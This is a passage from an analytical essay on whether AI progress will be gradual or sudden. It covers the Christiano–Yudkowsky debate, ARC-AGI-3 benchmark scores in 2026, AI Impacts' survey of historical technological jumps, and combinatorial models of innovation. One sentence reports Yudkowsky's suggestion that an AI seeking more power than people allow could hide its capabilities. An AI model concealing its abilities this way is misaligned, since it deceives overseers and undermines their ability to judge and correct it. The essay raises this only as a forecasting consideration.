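Christiano replied in 2018 that evolution never selected for science or engineering, a point AI Impacts also makes, so simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at them. In his view, the traits that evolution does select for change gradually, while others can change very fast. AI developers, by contrast, "will be optimizing for usefulness", so usefulness should improve gradually. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that makes ever better products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally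 sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because the company had overlooked something obvious for years.

Yudkowsky agreed that the curve should look at least somewhat different when people aim for general ability, but he argued that evolution didn't select humans for building nuclear plants either. It selected them for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the same brains turned out to be general enough for nuclear engineering. He saw no strong reason to expect that, just before human-level AI, there would be a system with most of its depth and breadth but a tenth of its practical impact.

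A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* thinks that simple changes probably did separate chimpanzees from humans, and that the real question is whether AI developers would fail to find such changes. That seems like the right question. Developers look hard for anything that improves a score or a product, but they could still miss an ability that nobody measures or pays for, or one that appears only after several changes that are each useless alone.

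*Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's reply, but its author became only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff. Human evolution deserves little weight as evidence either way, because it is a single case and had intermediate stages. *Homo erectus* probably had language and spread across most of the Old World without mathematics.

### Would somebody build a slightly worse version first?

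Christiano's main argument in 2018 was that competition tends to make progress gradual. If a technology would be extremely valuable, a slightly worse version would usually be very valuable too, and it should be easier to build. In a crowded and well-funded field, somebody will probably build the worse version first. Rivals will then keep improving on it, so each project will start from something nearly as good as what it produces. For a missing piece to cause a sudden jump, it would have to be an improvement that was easy to make but that everyone had overlooked despite large rewards for finding it.

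If this argument is right, jumps can still happen in small fields, where nobody has bothered to build the worse version. Jumps should become rarer as more people and money enter a field, so the argument applies more to AI now than when Christiano wrote it.

Yudkowsky replied that competition is good at finding uses for known ideas, but investors can't buy a better way to build minds until someone thinks of it, however much they would pay, and half an insight may be worth nothing. In the 2021 exchange with Christiano, he argued that important inventions often come from some "secret sauce" rather than from scaling up what existed before, and gave nuclear weapons and the first aeroplanes as examples. He also pointed out that no cryptocurrency with 95 per cent of Bitcoin's ideas and 10 per cent of its transactions existed a year before Bitcoin.

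Bitcoin is an awkward example because few people were working on digital money in 2008 and there was little money in the field. It shows that a new idea can lack a successful near-copy, but not that this happens when thousands of well-paid researchers are working on a problem.

The two arguments fit different kinds of advance. Christiano's argument is convincing for improvements to a method that already works, since every competitor can see what to improve and earns money from partial success. It is much weaker for a new method that does nothing useful until it is nearly complete. The Transformer falls between these cases because it was a new design, but its first versions were already useful and only several times as efficient as the networks they replaced.

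### Pass-or-fail measures

A measure of an ability can jump even when the ability improves steadily. Suppose a task has 20 steps and an AI agent fails the task if it gets any step wrong. As with components, the probabilities multiply, so an agent that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes only about 1 per cent of such tasks. The completion rate rises to about 12 per cent when the agent gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, 36 per cent at 95 per cent, and 82 per cent at 99 per cent.

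A fixed threshold can also produce a sudden jump, without any multiplication. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper about a benchmark in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely. The rate of progress is the same both times, but only the second rise crosses a level that matters to people.

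The economic effect of such jumps can be as sudden as the change in score, so they are more than artefacts of measurement. Someone who hires an agent to file a tax return wants the whole return to be right, and an agent that gets 19 steps out of 20 right may be worse than no agent at all. If the underlying ability improves smoothly, it gives warning of the jump, provided that somebody measures it.

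Yudkowsky gave two reasons why people might miss that warning. Regulators could keep moderately capable systems, such as self-driving cars, off the market until much more capable ones existed. And an AI system that wanted more power than people would allow it could hide how capable it was. In both cases people would see little change for years and then a great deal at once, even if AI capabilities had grown smoothly.

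### ARC-AGI-3, from under 1 per cent to 81

A good recent test is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and chooses one action per turn. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that ten members of the public tried each game, and that the foundation kept only games that at least two people had completed. The best AI models then available scored between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent.

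The scoring method makes weak performance look especially weak. An unfinished level scores zero, and a finished level scores the square of the model's efficiency, so a model that needs twice as many actions as a typical successful person gets a quarter of the marks. Players must complete the levels in order, and later levels count for more. In a five-level game, a model that finishes only the first level, using three times as many actions as the person, scores 0.7 per cent. A model that finishes all five using twice as many actions scores 25 per cent, and one that matches the person's number of actions scores 100 per cent.

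A score on the benchmark also resembles a minimum over several skills. A player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a route to it, and failing at any one of these can leave it stuck. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* described the test as the "lowest common denominator" of several such demands.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed flat at first. In *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, ddxgz reports 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, although both models had improved on many other benchmarks. Scores then rose quickly. The July scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, the September score from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November scores from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

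| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on the standard setup | The same score as odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 1 to 199 |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 1 to 66 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 1 to 12 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 1 to 2.3 |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.7 to 1 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 4.3 to 1 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 2.4 to 1 |

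Successive records rose by 1, 6, 22, 33 and 19 percentage points, which looks like a sudden surge in the middle. When the scores are converted to odds, the increases are far more even, at factors of about 3, 6, 5, 4 and 3. Odds are often a better scale for scores that can't go below 0 or above 100, but they may not track the underlying ability here. The records also came at uneven intervals, and the two in July were only 15 days apart.

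The size of any discontinuity depends just as much on whether progress is measured in percentage points or proportionally. The best score rose by one percentage point in the little over two months between March and 1 June. At that rate, the step from GPT-5.6 Sol to Claude Opus 5 equalled about four years of progress. But the best score also tripled over those two months, and the step was slightly less than fourfold, so measured proportionally it equalled less than three months of progress. Because the record starts only in March, and so close to zero, we can't tell from it which trend was the right one to extend.

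Other evidence also suggests gradual improvement beneath the low scores. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 saw objects and systems where its predecessor had seen pictures. The model succeeded on early levels but then pursued a wrong sub-goal. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6 was the first verified frontier model to solve a whole game. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before.

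Even so, the later models do show something like a threshold. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally needs about as few actions as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to solve games wastefully long before it solved them efficiently. The finding means that small differences in understanding could produce large differences in score. On the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 84 per cent and Inkling 2 Small scores 82 per cent, but on ARC-AGI-3 they score 72 and 3 per cent. ARC Prize's list mixes different test setups, however, so part of that gap may have another cause.

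The missing piece can be in the software that runs the model. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders explain that the standard software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. When they kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with no change to the model itself.

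OpenAI already used both settings in its own products. This fits Christiano's argument, because developers had found the improvement where customers were paying for it, and it was missing only from a deliberately generic test. Part of the rise in scores may therefore come from models coping better with a poor memory rather than from better reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepted that general settings available to every customer are fair.

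ARC Prize now reports scores for two setups: a standard one, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and one with an adapter that preserves its reasoning. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent, however much reasoning the testers allowed. On the standard setup, it scored 17.5 per cent with low reasoning effort and 62.7 per cent with the maximum. Extra reasoning apparently made up for some of the lost memory, which is the kind of substitution Google DeepMind had in mind. However, the model scored 35.2 per cent with reasoning turned off, more than with low effort, and the adapter scores were so close to 100 that extra reasoning had little room to help.

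Other improvements came from many components combined. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.6 per cent on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 contest with one graphics card and no internet access. Frieder attributes this score to many complementary choices, including ways to fit a large model into limited memory and files in which the agent records the rules it has confirmed.

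We can't tell from the scores how much of the rise came from developers aiming at the benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer could train a model on many invented games of the same type, and its designers believe something similar happened with their two earlier benchmarks. If it happened again, the fast rise would be better evidence of how quickly developers can fix a weakness once someone publishes a test for it than of general ability.

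Scores on broader measures rose less. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index of overall capability. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162, though its ARC-AGI-3 score was only an eighth of GPT-6 Astra's. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and beat GPT-6 Astra at software engineering. ARC Prize does not regard a perfect ARC-AGI-3 score as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

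## How often has technology jumped in the past?

Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts searched for jumps in the records of technologies such as ships, bridges and explosives, which go back centuries, whereas scores on ARC-AGI-3 go back only to March 2026. The group wanted a *base rate*, meaning how often technologies in general jump, as a starting point for judging whether AI will.

### How AI Impacts found and measured jumps

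AI Impacts began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. Its researchers collected them by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. They then looked for measures that each technology ought to have improved, and kept those with usable figures. For the cotton gin, which takes the seeds out of cotton, one such measure is the weight of cotton a worker can clean in a day.

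The researchers measured a jump as the number of years the progress would have taken at the previous rate, minus the years it actually took. To find the previous rate, they first decided whether the trend so far looked linear or exponential. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now stands at 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. Catching up to the old trend doesn't count, so if nothing happens for a century and then a century's worth of progress arrives at once, the jump is zero.

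Many of the records were short or noisy, so a new point could land far from the extended trend without being surprising. A researcher therefore judged whether each jump clearly broke an established trend, and AI Impacts calls the jumps that did "robust". The final counts cover 38 trends in about 21 areas and come from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in April 2020.

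| | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 100 years and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

There are fewer events than jumps because one event can break several trends. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists the ten events in the last column: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop flight across it, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, a German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War, the first intercontinental missile, and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Another five events caused robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. The remaining 48 broke trends so unclear that the breaks may mean little. Grace expected many small errors in the data, but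 would have been surprised if correcting them added or removed more than three events in the list of ten.

### Four cases

The George Washington Bridge in New York is the simplest example of a jump. From 1826 to 1929, the longest suspension span grew from 176 to 564 metres, or 3.8 metres a year, according to *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020). In 1931 the bridge added more than 500 metres to the record, about 130 years of progress at that rate. Its designer relied on a then-unconfirmed theory that the weight of a long deck helps to keep it steady, so it needs less stiffening. The deck was about 350 times as long as it was thick, compared with the usual ratio of 60.

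Nuclear weapons made a much bigger jump, at least in power for a given weight. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, which is two doublings. The Fat Man bomb of 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That is another 11 doublings, or more than 5,000 years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact dates and estimates the jump at about 7,000 years, or more than 3,000 if the earlier trend was a straight line.

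The same bombs show no clear jump in cost. In 2014 dollars, they cost about $16,800 to make for each ton of TNT they could replace, or $111,000 with a share of development costs. A ton of TNT had cost about $10,500 in 1920, but that covers only the explosive, not a finished bomb, so the true costs may have been closer. Christiano estimated in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* that nuclear bombing did not become ten times cheaper than conventional firebombing, for the same number of deaths, until about 1950. Cost improved rapidly over several years, even though energy per kilogram made seven millennia of progress in a day.

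The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liners. AI Impacts measures this as a jump of 351 years ahead of the trend. But aircraft had become fast gradually. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the best liner averaged in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aircraft got faster for 16 years before one could fly the necessary 1,600 miles, so all of that progress entered the Atlantic record at once.

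Penicillin did not cause a sudden drop in deaths from syphilis, one of its main early uses, even though it looked like a sudden advance. American companies began to mass-produce it between 1942 and 1944. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* examines American deaths from the disease between 1916 and 2015 and finds no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. Doctors already had a drug nicknamed the "magic bullet", which seems to have worked nearly as well as penicillin in patients who took it, although it was far more unpleasant. Penicillin may have greatly reduced the suffering caused by treatment, but nobody kept a record of that suffering.

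### What the large jumps had in common

Two of the ten large jumps came with new physics. Nuclear weapons use a kind of energy that no earlier explosive had. The 1987 superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance, worked at about 90 degrees above absolute zero, although physicists had thought their theory ruled out anything above about 30. Christiano, who usually expects gradual progress, thinks the case for a jump was stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other technology. Only a few kinds of stored energy exist, and the gap between chemical and nuclear energy is huge. A chain reaction also leaves little room for a weaker but cheaper bomb, so the usual argument that somebody will build a slightly worse version first hardly applies.

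New physics doesn't reliably bring jumps, though. Grace looked at eight trends in basic physics and found them no more prone to jumps than the rest. Particle accelerators, for instance, improved quite smoothly.

The Atlantic flight and the first intercontinental missile both had to cross a threshold. A missile flies unpowered for most of its journey, so it must start out extremely fast to cross an ocean. Grace calculates that it needs about 7,000 knots for the shortest Atlantic crossing, at a time when the fastest aircraft in the data had reached 288. The first missile to cover the distance therefore had to beat the speed record by centuries of progress at the earlier rate. Someone tracking the range and speed of smaller rockets could have predicted this, so a threshold can produce a jump that surprises only people who were tracking a less informative measure.

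Other jumps happened in measures that few people were trying to improve. The *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It never filled its holds and lost money for years, and it took about four decades for anyone to build a larger ship. The Paris gun fired shells 42 kilometres high, but the shells were small and the gunners could barely aim them at anything smaller than a city. Its builders wanted to frighten Parisians, and they may have been able to build such a gun some time before they had a reason to.

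AI Impacts found more jumps in product features, such as the size of a ship, than in measures closer to what the product is for. The 16 trends in features averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. Features are also easier to measure, which makes their jumps easier to find. Progress in the speed of Atlantic crossings was more incremental when shipping companies competed for a famous speed title than later, when aircraft held the record and fewer people were trying to break it. AI Impacts regards this as weak support for the idea that neglected measures jump more often.

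A jump often marks the start of faster progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace made this comparison quickly and thought somebody should check it before relying on it.

### Sempere's survey

AI Impacts went looking for jumps, so the share of its trends that contain one is roughly an upper limit for technology in general. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. Sempere read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the technologies, or 24 per cent, had a jump that Sempere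 called big.

This method counts jumps that nobody has good figures for. Sempere includes the printing press, for example. AI Impacts found that after printing arrived, book production went from doubling every 104 years to doubling every 43, but it didn't find a robust jump. Sempere thought this showed that requiring clear data excludes real cases. But one person's impression of an encyclopedia article is a weak test, and Sempere admitted that someone interested in jumps might see too many.

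The two projects overlap enough for a rough check. An AI Impacts researcher commented that the group had investigated eight of Sempere's 50 technologies. Sempere had rated seven of them as plausible big jumps and the eighth as a possible medium one. AI Impacts found jumps in three, all large and robust. If closer study confirmed the same share of Sempere's 12 big jumps, between four and five would remain, or about 9 per cent of the 50 technologies. Sempere independently guessed that a third would be confirmed, which gives 8 per cent. AI Impacts' figure is 32 per cent of trends. Technologies and trends are different units, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that AI Impacts' search for jumps raised its figure considerably.

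### How much depends on the measure

Explosives jumped in power but not clearly in cost, and many other technologies would also show a jump on one measure but not another. The first Atlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, took 16 hours to send 98 words. For short messages, that was a jump equal to 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate, but a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as the largest language model of a few months earlier, but its error at predicting text stayed close to the existing trend. Commenters on Sempere's post disagreed about whether GPT-3 was a jump.

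The choice of curve can matter just as much. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend fitted to the size of British warships. But their size had been growing more like a hyperbola, the faster-than-exponential curve that some models of AI progress predict. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead, and the earlier jumps in warship size disappear.

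Counting in years also makes jumps hard to find in a fast-moving field. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet mislabelled 16.4 per cent of the images in an annual competition, whereas every team in the previous two years had mislabelled at least 25 per cent. Researchers remember this as the start of the deep learning boom. Yet AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at only three to six years of progress, depending on how one transforms the error rate, with only two earlier years for comparison.

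If algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, a company that found a tenfold improvement overnight would be only a little over two years ahead. A commenter on Sempere's post imagined a secret trillion-dollar AI project at a time when the largest projects cost about $100 million. At the rate AI computing was then growing, that project would have been slightly less than four years ahead. AI Impacts would not have counted either advance as a jump, though both could have changed who led the field.

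Another commenter objected to the whole exercise, arguing that with enough digging through archives, almost anything looks continuous to a few specialists, but most people aren't specialists. The commenter asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the point of view of the Aztecs. The objection is fair if the question is whether AI will surprise governments. It matters less if the question is whether one laboratory could get far ahead of the others, since those laboratories employ the specialists.

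The counts also leave out measures that start from zero, as the driverless deliveries did. The first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, and nobody had flown a series of smaller ones before it. AI may also "start high" on something that matters. AI Impacts replies that people would already have been pursuing any important end by other means, so a broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, would jump too. That seems right for most products, but it is less reassuring if the broader measure responds only after a delay, for example because a new system has to spread through the economy before anyone's profits change.

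### What a low base rate implies for AI

The trends AI Impacts studied each averaged about one robust jump of more than a century's worth of progress per thousand years. For any one measure, that is about a 1 per cent chance of such a jump per decade. But someone who followed 50 independent measures at this rate for ten years would have about a 40 per cent chance of seeing at least one. A large jump on some AI benchmark would therefore be weak evidence that AI as a whole is about to jump.

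However, the share of progress that comes from large jumps may matter more for takeoff than the chance of a jump per year. Large jumps are rare, but each one accounts for a lot of progress. On average, robust jumps of over a century made up 14 per cent of the total progress in a trend. If human-level AI is a point along such a trend, the chance that a large jump carries AI past it is about 14 per cent, however long AI takes to get there. The figure for technology in general is probably lower, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to jump. Grace still thought afterwards that large jumps were more common than the group had first believed.

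Sempere began with roughly a 10 per cent chance that a technology ever has a large, robust jump and, if it does, a 1 per cent chance that the jump happens in any given year. For AI, Sempere raised these to 30 and 2 per cent, partly because of GPT-3, and described the adjustment as unprincipled. Even the higher figures give only a 5 or 6 per cent chance of such a jump in AI in any given decade. But they depend on people doing the research, and Sempere noted that they might not apply once AI does it.

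### Does AI belong with bridges and explosives?

Yudkowsky doubts that the history of other technologies is much of a guide to AI. In a passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, Yudkowsky calls self-improvement the sharpest break with the past, but also cites the gap between humans and chimpanzees, which "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence. If there is such a threshold, the relevant precedent is the one earlier time general intelligence appeared, rather than the development of technologies such as bridges and ships.

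People who share this doubt sometimes imagine someone in 1800 who learns that a future bomb will use entirely new physics to destroy a city. To guess whether it would also destroy the world, that person should try to work out the physics. They would learn almost nothing from the record of steam engines and telescopes, because the force of an explosion doesn't depend on how quickly people improved other machines.

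People who give the historical record more weight would start from the base rate of jumps and abandon it on learning a specific fact, such as that the atomic bomb used new physics. They ask which fact about AI would justify doing the same. If developers reach human-level AI by improving today's language models, it is hard to name one, and the ordinary record seems a reasonable guide. If Byrnes is right that human-level AI will take a different and still undiscovered learning algorithm, that algorithm could be to language models roughly what fission was to TNT. History also shows how often a whole field of researchers overlooks a large improvement, and that pattern could carry over to AI even if the record of particular technologies, such as bridges, does not.

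Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that Yudkowsky's comparison of AI to nuclear technology concerns a nuclear pile, not the 7,000-year jump in explosive power. A pile, an early kind of reactor, changes quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive as people add material. The change depends on how many further fissions each fission causes on average. At 0.99, each fission leads to about 100 in total, counting itself, and then the reaction dies out. At 1.01, the reaction grows about 20,000-fold in a thousand rounds and keeps going. The pile's behaviour therefore changes completely even though the engineers add material gradually and the number rises smoothly from 0.99 to 1.01. AI Impacts' records of technologies such as bridges and ships could hardly show whether AI research has a similar tipping point, because those technologies don't design their successors.

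## Can combining existing technologies cause a sudden acceleration?

Existing technologies supply parts for new ones, even when they can't design them. The first aeroplane joined a glider to an internal combustion engine, and Gutenberg's printing press combined movable type, paper, ink and a wine press. If most inventions are combinations like these, each one adds to the stock available to later inventors. Ten technologies make 45 possible pairs. The eleventh adds 10 more, and the hundred-and-first adds 100. Progress could then speed up enormously even if every invention were small.

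Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, studied a rule that gives the number of goods in each period from the number in the period before:

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ + Σ αᵢ·C(Mₜ, i), summed from i = 1 to i = Mₜ

Mₜ is the number of different goods that exist at time t, and i is the number of goods in a combination. C(Mₜ, i) is the number of ways to choose i goods out of Mₜ. With ten goods, it is 10 for i = 1, 45 for i = 2 and 120 for i = 3. The weight αᵢ is the chance that any one combination of i goods yields a useful new good in that period. αᵢ falls as i rises because larger combinations are harder to find and test. The term for i = 1 covers changes to a single good, such as a better axe.

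### A slow start and then an explosion

Suppose that only pairs matter and that each pair has a chance a of yielding something new. M goods make about M²/2 pairs, so in continuous time

dM/dt = (a/2)M²

The solution is M(t) = M₀/(1 − aM₀t/2), where M₀ is the number of goods at the start. M(t) becomes infinite at t = 2/(aM₀), which is t = 200 when M₀ = 10 and a = 0.001.

| Time | Number of goods |
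|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 100 | 20 |
| 150 | 40 |
| 190 | 200 |
| 199 | 2,000 |
| 200 | infinite |

Each doubling of the number of goods takes half as long as the one before. This growth again follows the curve dA/dt = k·Aʳ, with r = 2 because goods combine in pairs. The acceleration involves no large insight, since every new good adds exactly one to the total.

Someone with patchy records could still mistake the curve for a jump. Suppose time is measured in years and records survive only for years 0, 100 and 190. The number of goods doubled to 20 in the first century. At that rate, reaching 200 would have taken another 332 years, but it took 90, so by AI Impacts' method the last record is about 240 years ahead of the trend. Annual records would show growth speeding up gradually, reaching about 10 per cent in the final year.

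Steel and colleagues also analysed a random version, in which goods arrive one at a time. If there are n goods and only pairs can be combined, the average wait for the next good is 2/(a·n(n − 1)). These waits shrink so fast that their sum is finite. In the example above it is 222 years, slightly longer than on the smooth curve, and more than half of that time, 117 years, is spent going from 10 goods to 20. If inventors could only modify single goods, the waits would shrink more slowly, their sum would have no limit, and growth would be ordinary exponential.

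Combinations may matter very little at first. Steel and colleagues' main example starts with ten goods, and αᵢ is 0.01 for single goods, 0.0001 for pairs, and so on. With ten goods, about 96 per cent of new goods come from changes to single goods, but with 200 goods only a third do. The explosion takes 242 periods on average, with a standard deviation of 12. When each good also had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing in each period, seven of ten simulated runs exploded and three died out. Runs that reached about 100 goods exploded soon afterwards.

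Some goods also help to make others without being used up, as hammers and computers do. Hordijk and Kauffman (2022), in *Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets in a Simple Model of Technological Evolution*, simulated economies of about a thousand goods and looked for self-sustaining networks, in which each good is made with the help of some good in the network. Such networks hardly ever appeared when each good had a 0.3 per cent chance of helping to make any given product, and nearly always appeared at 0.6 per cent. Once one appeared, it often included almost the whole economy. But this help didn't make new goods arrive faster in the simulation, so the sudden change was in how goods depended on each other, not in how fast the economy grew.

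### The Industrial Revolution

World income per person stayed between about $450 and $700 a year, in 1990 prices, until the Industrial Revolution, and had passed $7,600 by 2008. Historians and economists have attributed the rise to English political institutions, Protestant religion and many other special causes. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) argues that no special cause is necessary. People have always tinkered with and combined goods, and each new good can be used in further combinations. In the paper's model, this steady tinkering produces a long period of slow change followed by a takeoff.

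To test this, they allowed combinations of up to four goods and put the number of goods into a standard growth model, where it multiplies the output from a given amount of labour and capital. The model roughly reproduced world output from AD 1 to 2015.

This fit is weaker evidence than it may seem. Koppl and colleagues chose the settings to match the data, and they took population, which also rose sharply, from historical estimates instead of explaining it. M also can't be a literal count of goods, because their model starts in AD 1 with only 50 or 88, whereas Steel and colleagues guess that people in Mesopotamia had thousands of tools 3,000 years earlier.

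The model also leaves the date of the takeoff open. In the pairs-only case, halving a moves the explosion from year 200 to year 400. Koppl and colleagues accept that rulers who seize other people's goods make successful inventions rarer, but reply that any success rate above zero eventually produces a takeoff. The wait could be very long, though. If good institutions doubled the success rate, they could explain why the takeoff came around 1800 and not many centuries later, which is much of what historians want to know.

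Koppl and colleagues are wary of using such curves for forecasts. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended a similar curve for world population and found that it predicted an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade, long before it neared the rates their curve predicted.

### Old inventions drop out of use

In the recursion, unless goods disappear, a flint scraper is as likely to go into a new invention as the latest computer chip. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, asked what happens if inventions become less useful with age. They measured an invention's age by how many inventions have come after it, and let each new invention combine k earlier ones.

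Suppose first that an invention with s successors has a weight of s^(−γ), where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, an invention with 10,000 successors has a hundredth of the weight of one with a single successor. The combined weight of all N inventions then grows as N^(1−γ), and the number of inventions grows as

dN/dt ∝ N^(k(1−γ))

An explosion requires an exponent above 1, which means k > 1/(1 − γ). Combining pairs of earlier inventions is enough if γ is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, pairs give exponential growth, and at 0.6 an explosion requires inventors to combine at least three earlier inventions each time.

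If ageing is exponential, no explosion occurs for any k. Suppose each new invention reduces the weight of every older one by 1 per cent. The combined weight then never exceeds about 100. In effect, inventors are always working with the latest hundred or so inventions, and new ones eventually arrive at a constant rate. But before many inventions have aged, the curve looks just like the start of an explosion, so we can't predict from early data whether one will happen.

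There is some evidence that old technologies stay useful for a long time. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) cites research on American patents which found that over 80 per cent of technologies ever developed are still used in new patents. However, a broad technology can survive while people forget most of the inventions in it.

Solé and colleagues also fitted the simplest model, with pairs and no ageing, to the number of American patents since 1980. The fitted curve became infinite in 2027. They cautioned that it was hard to know which years to include and that changes at the patent office had affected the figures. Patents had grown roughly exponentially during the Industrial Revolution and more slowly than that for most of the time since. Later figures don't support the explosion either. By 2019 the fitted curve has the total rising by about 11 per cent a year, but the 390,000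 patents granted that year added less than 4 per cent to a total of more than ten million.

### More goods or better goods?

The number of goods is a poor measure of their value. Koppl and colleagues address this by assuming that every good they count raises the value of output, since people have little reason to keep making anything else. But in their model, going from 100 goods to 101 raises output by 1 per cent, whatever the new good is. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, a review of this research, gives the example of the light bulb, which mattered because it was better than a candle, not because it gave people a second source of light.

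Jones builds a model around this point. N ingredients make 2^N possible recipes, because each recipe either includes an ingredient or leaves it out. The quality of each recipe is a random draw, and the economy uses only the best one found so far. After K draws, the quality of the best recipe is typically about the level that one recipe in K exceeds. That level depends on the *tail* of the distribution, meaning how quickly recipes become rarer as quality rises.

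| Ingredients | Recipes | Best recipe, normal distribution | Best recipe, exponential distribution | Best recipe, Pareto with index 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 32 |
| 20 | 1 million | 4.8 | 13.9 | 1,024 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 7.0 | 27.7 | 1 million |

Each extra ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes, but if recipe quality follows an exponential distribution, it adds only about 0.7 to the quality of the best one. If the number of ingredients grows by 2 per cent a year, productivity also grows by 2 per cent a year in the long run. With a normal distribution, it grows half as fast. In both cases growth is steady, even though the number of possible recipes explodes. With the fatter tail of a lognormal distribution, the growth rate keeps rising. Under a Pareto distribution productivity explodes, even with an index of 2, at which the largest of many advances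 makes up only a small share of their total.

But thin tails alone don't prevent an explosion. Steady growth in Jones's model also depends on the assumption that ingredients come from researchers, whose number grows with the population. If the number of ingredients instead followed the pairs-only curve, it would become infinite in year 200. Under an exponential distribution, the quality of the best recipe is proportional to the number of ingredients, so it would become infinite then too.

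The patent record offers some support for thin tails. When tails are thin, each record-breaking idea is only slightly better than the last, so steady growth requires more and more of them. Jones compares this with an older model by the economist Samuel Kortum, which has a Pareto tail and far fewer draws, so a constant flow of new ideas is enough for steady growth. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fitted Kortum's model, but they received 186,000 in 2019. Jones acknowledges that legal changes may have altered what counts as a patent. A separate count of breakthrough patents, identified by their wording, rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, though it was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980.

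### Someone has to find the useful combinations

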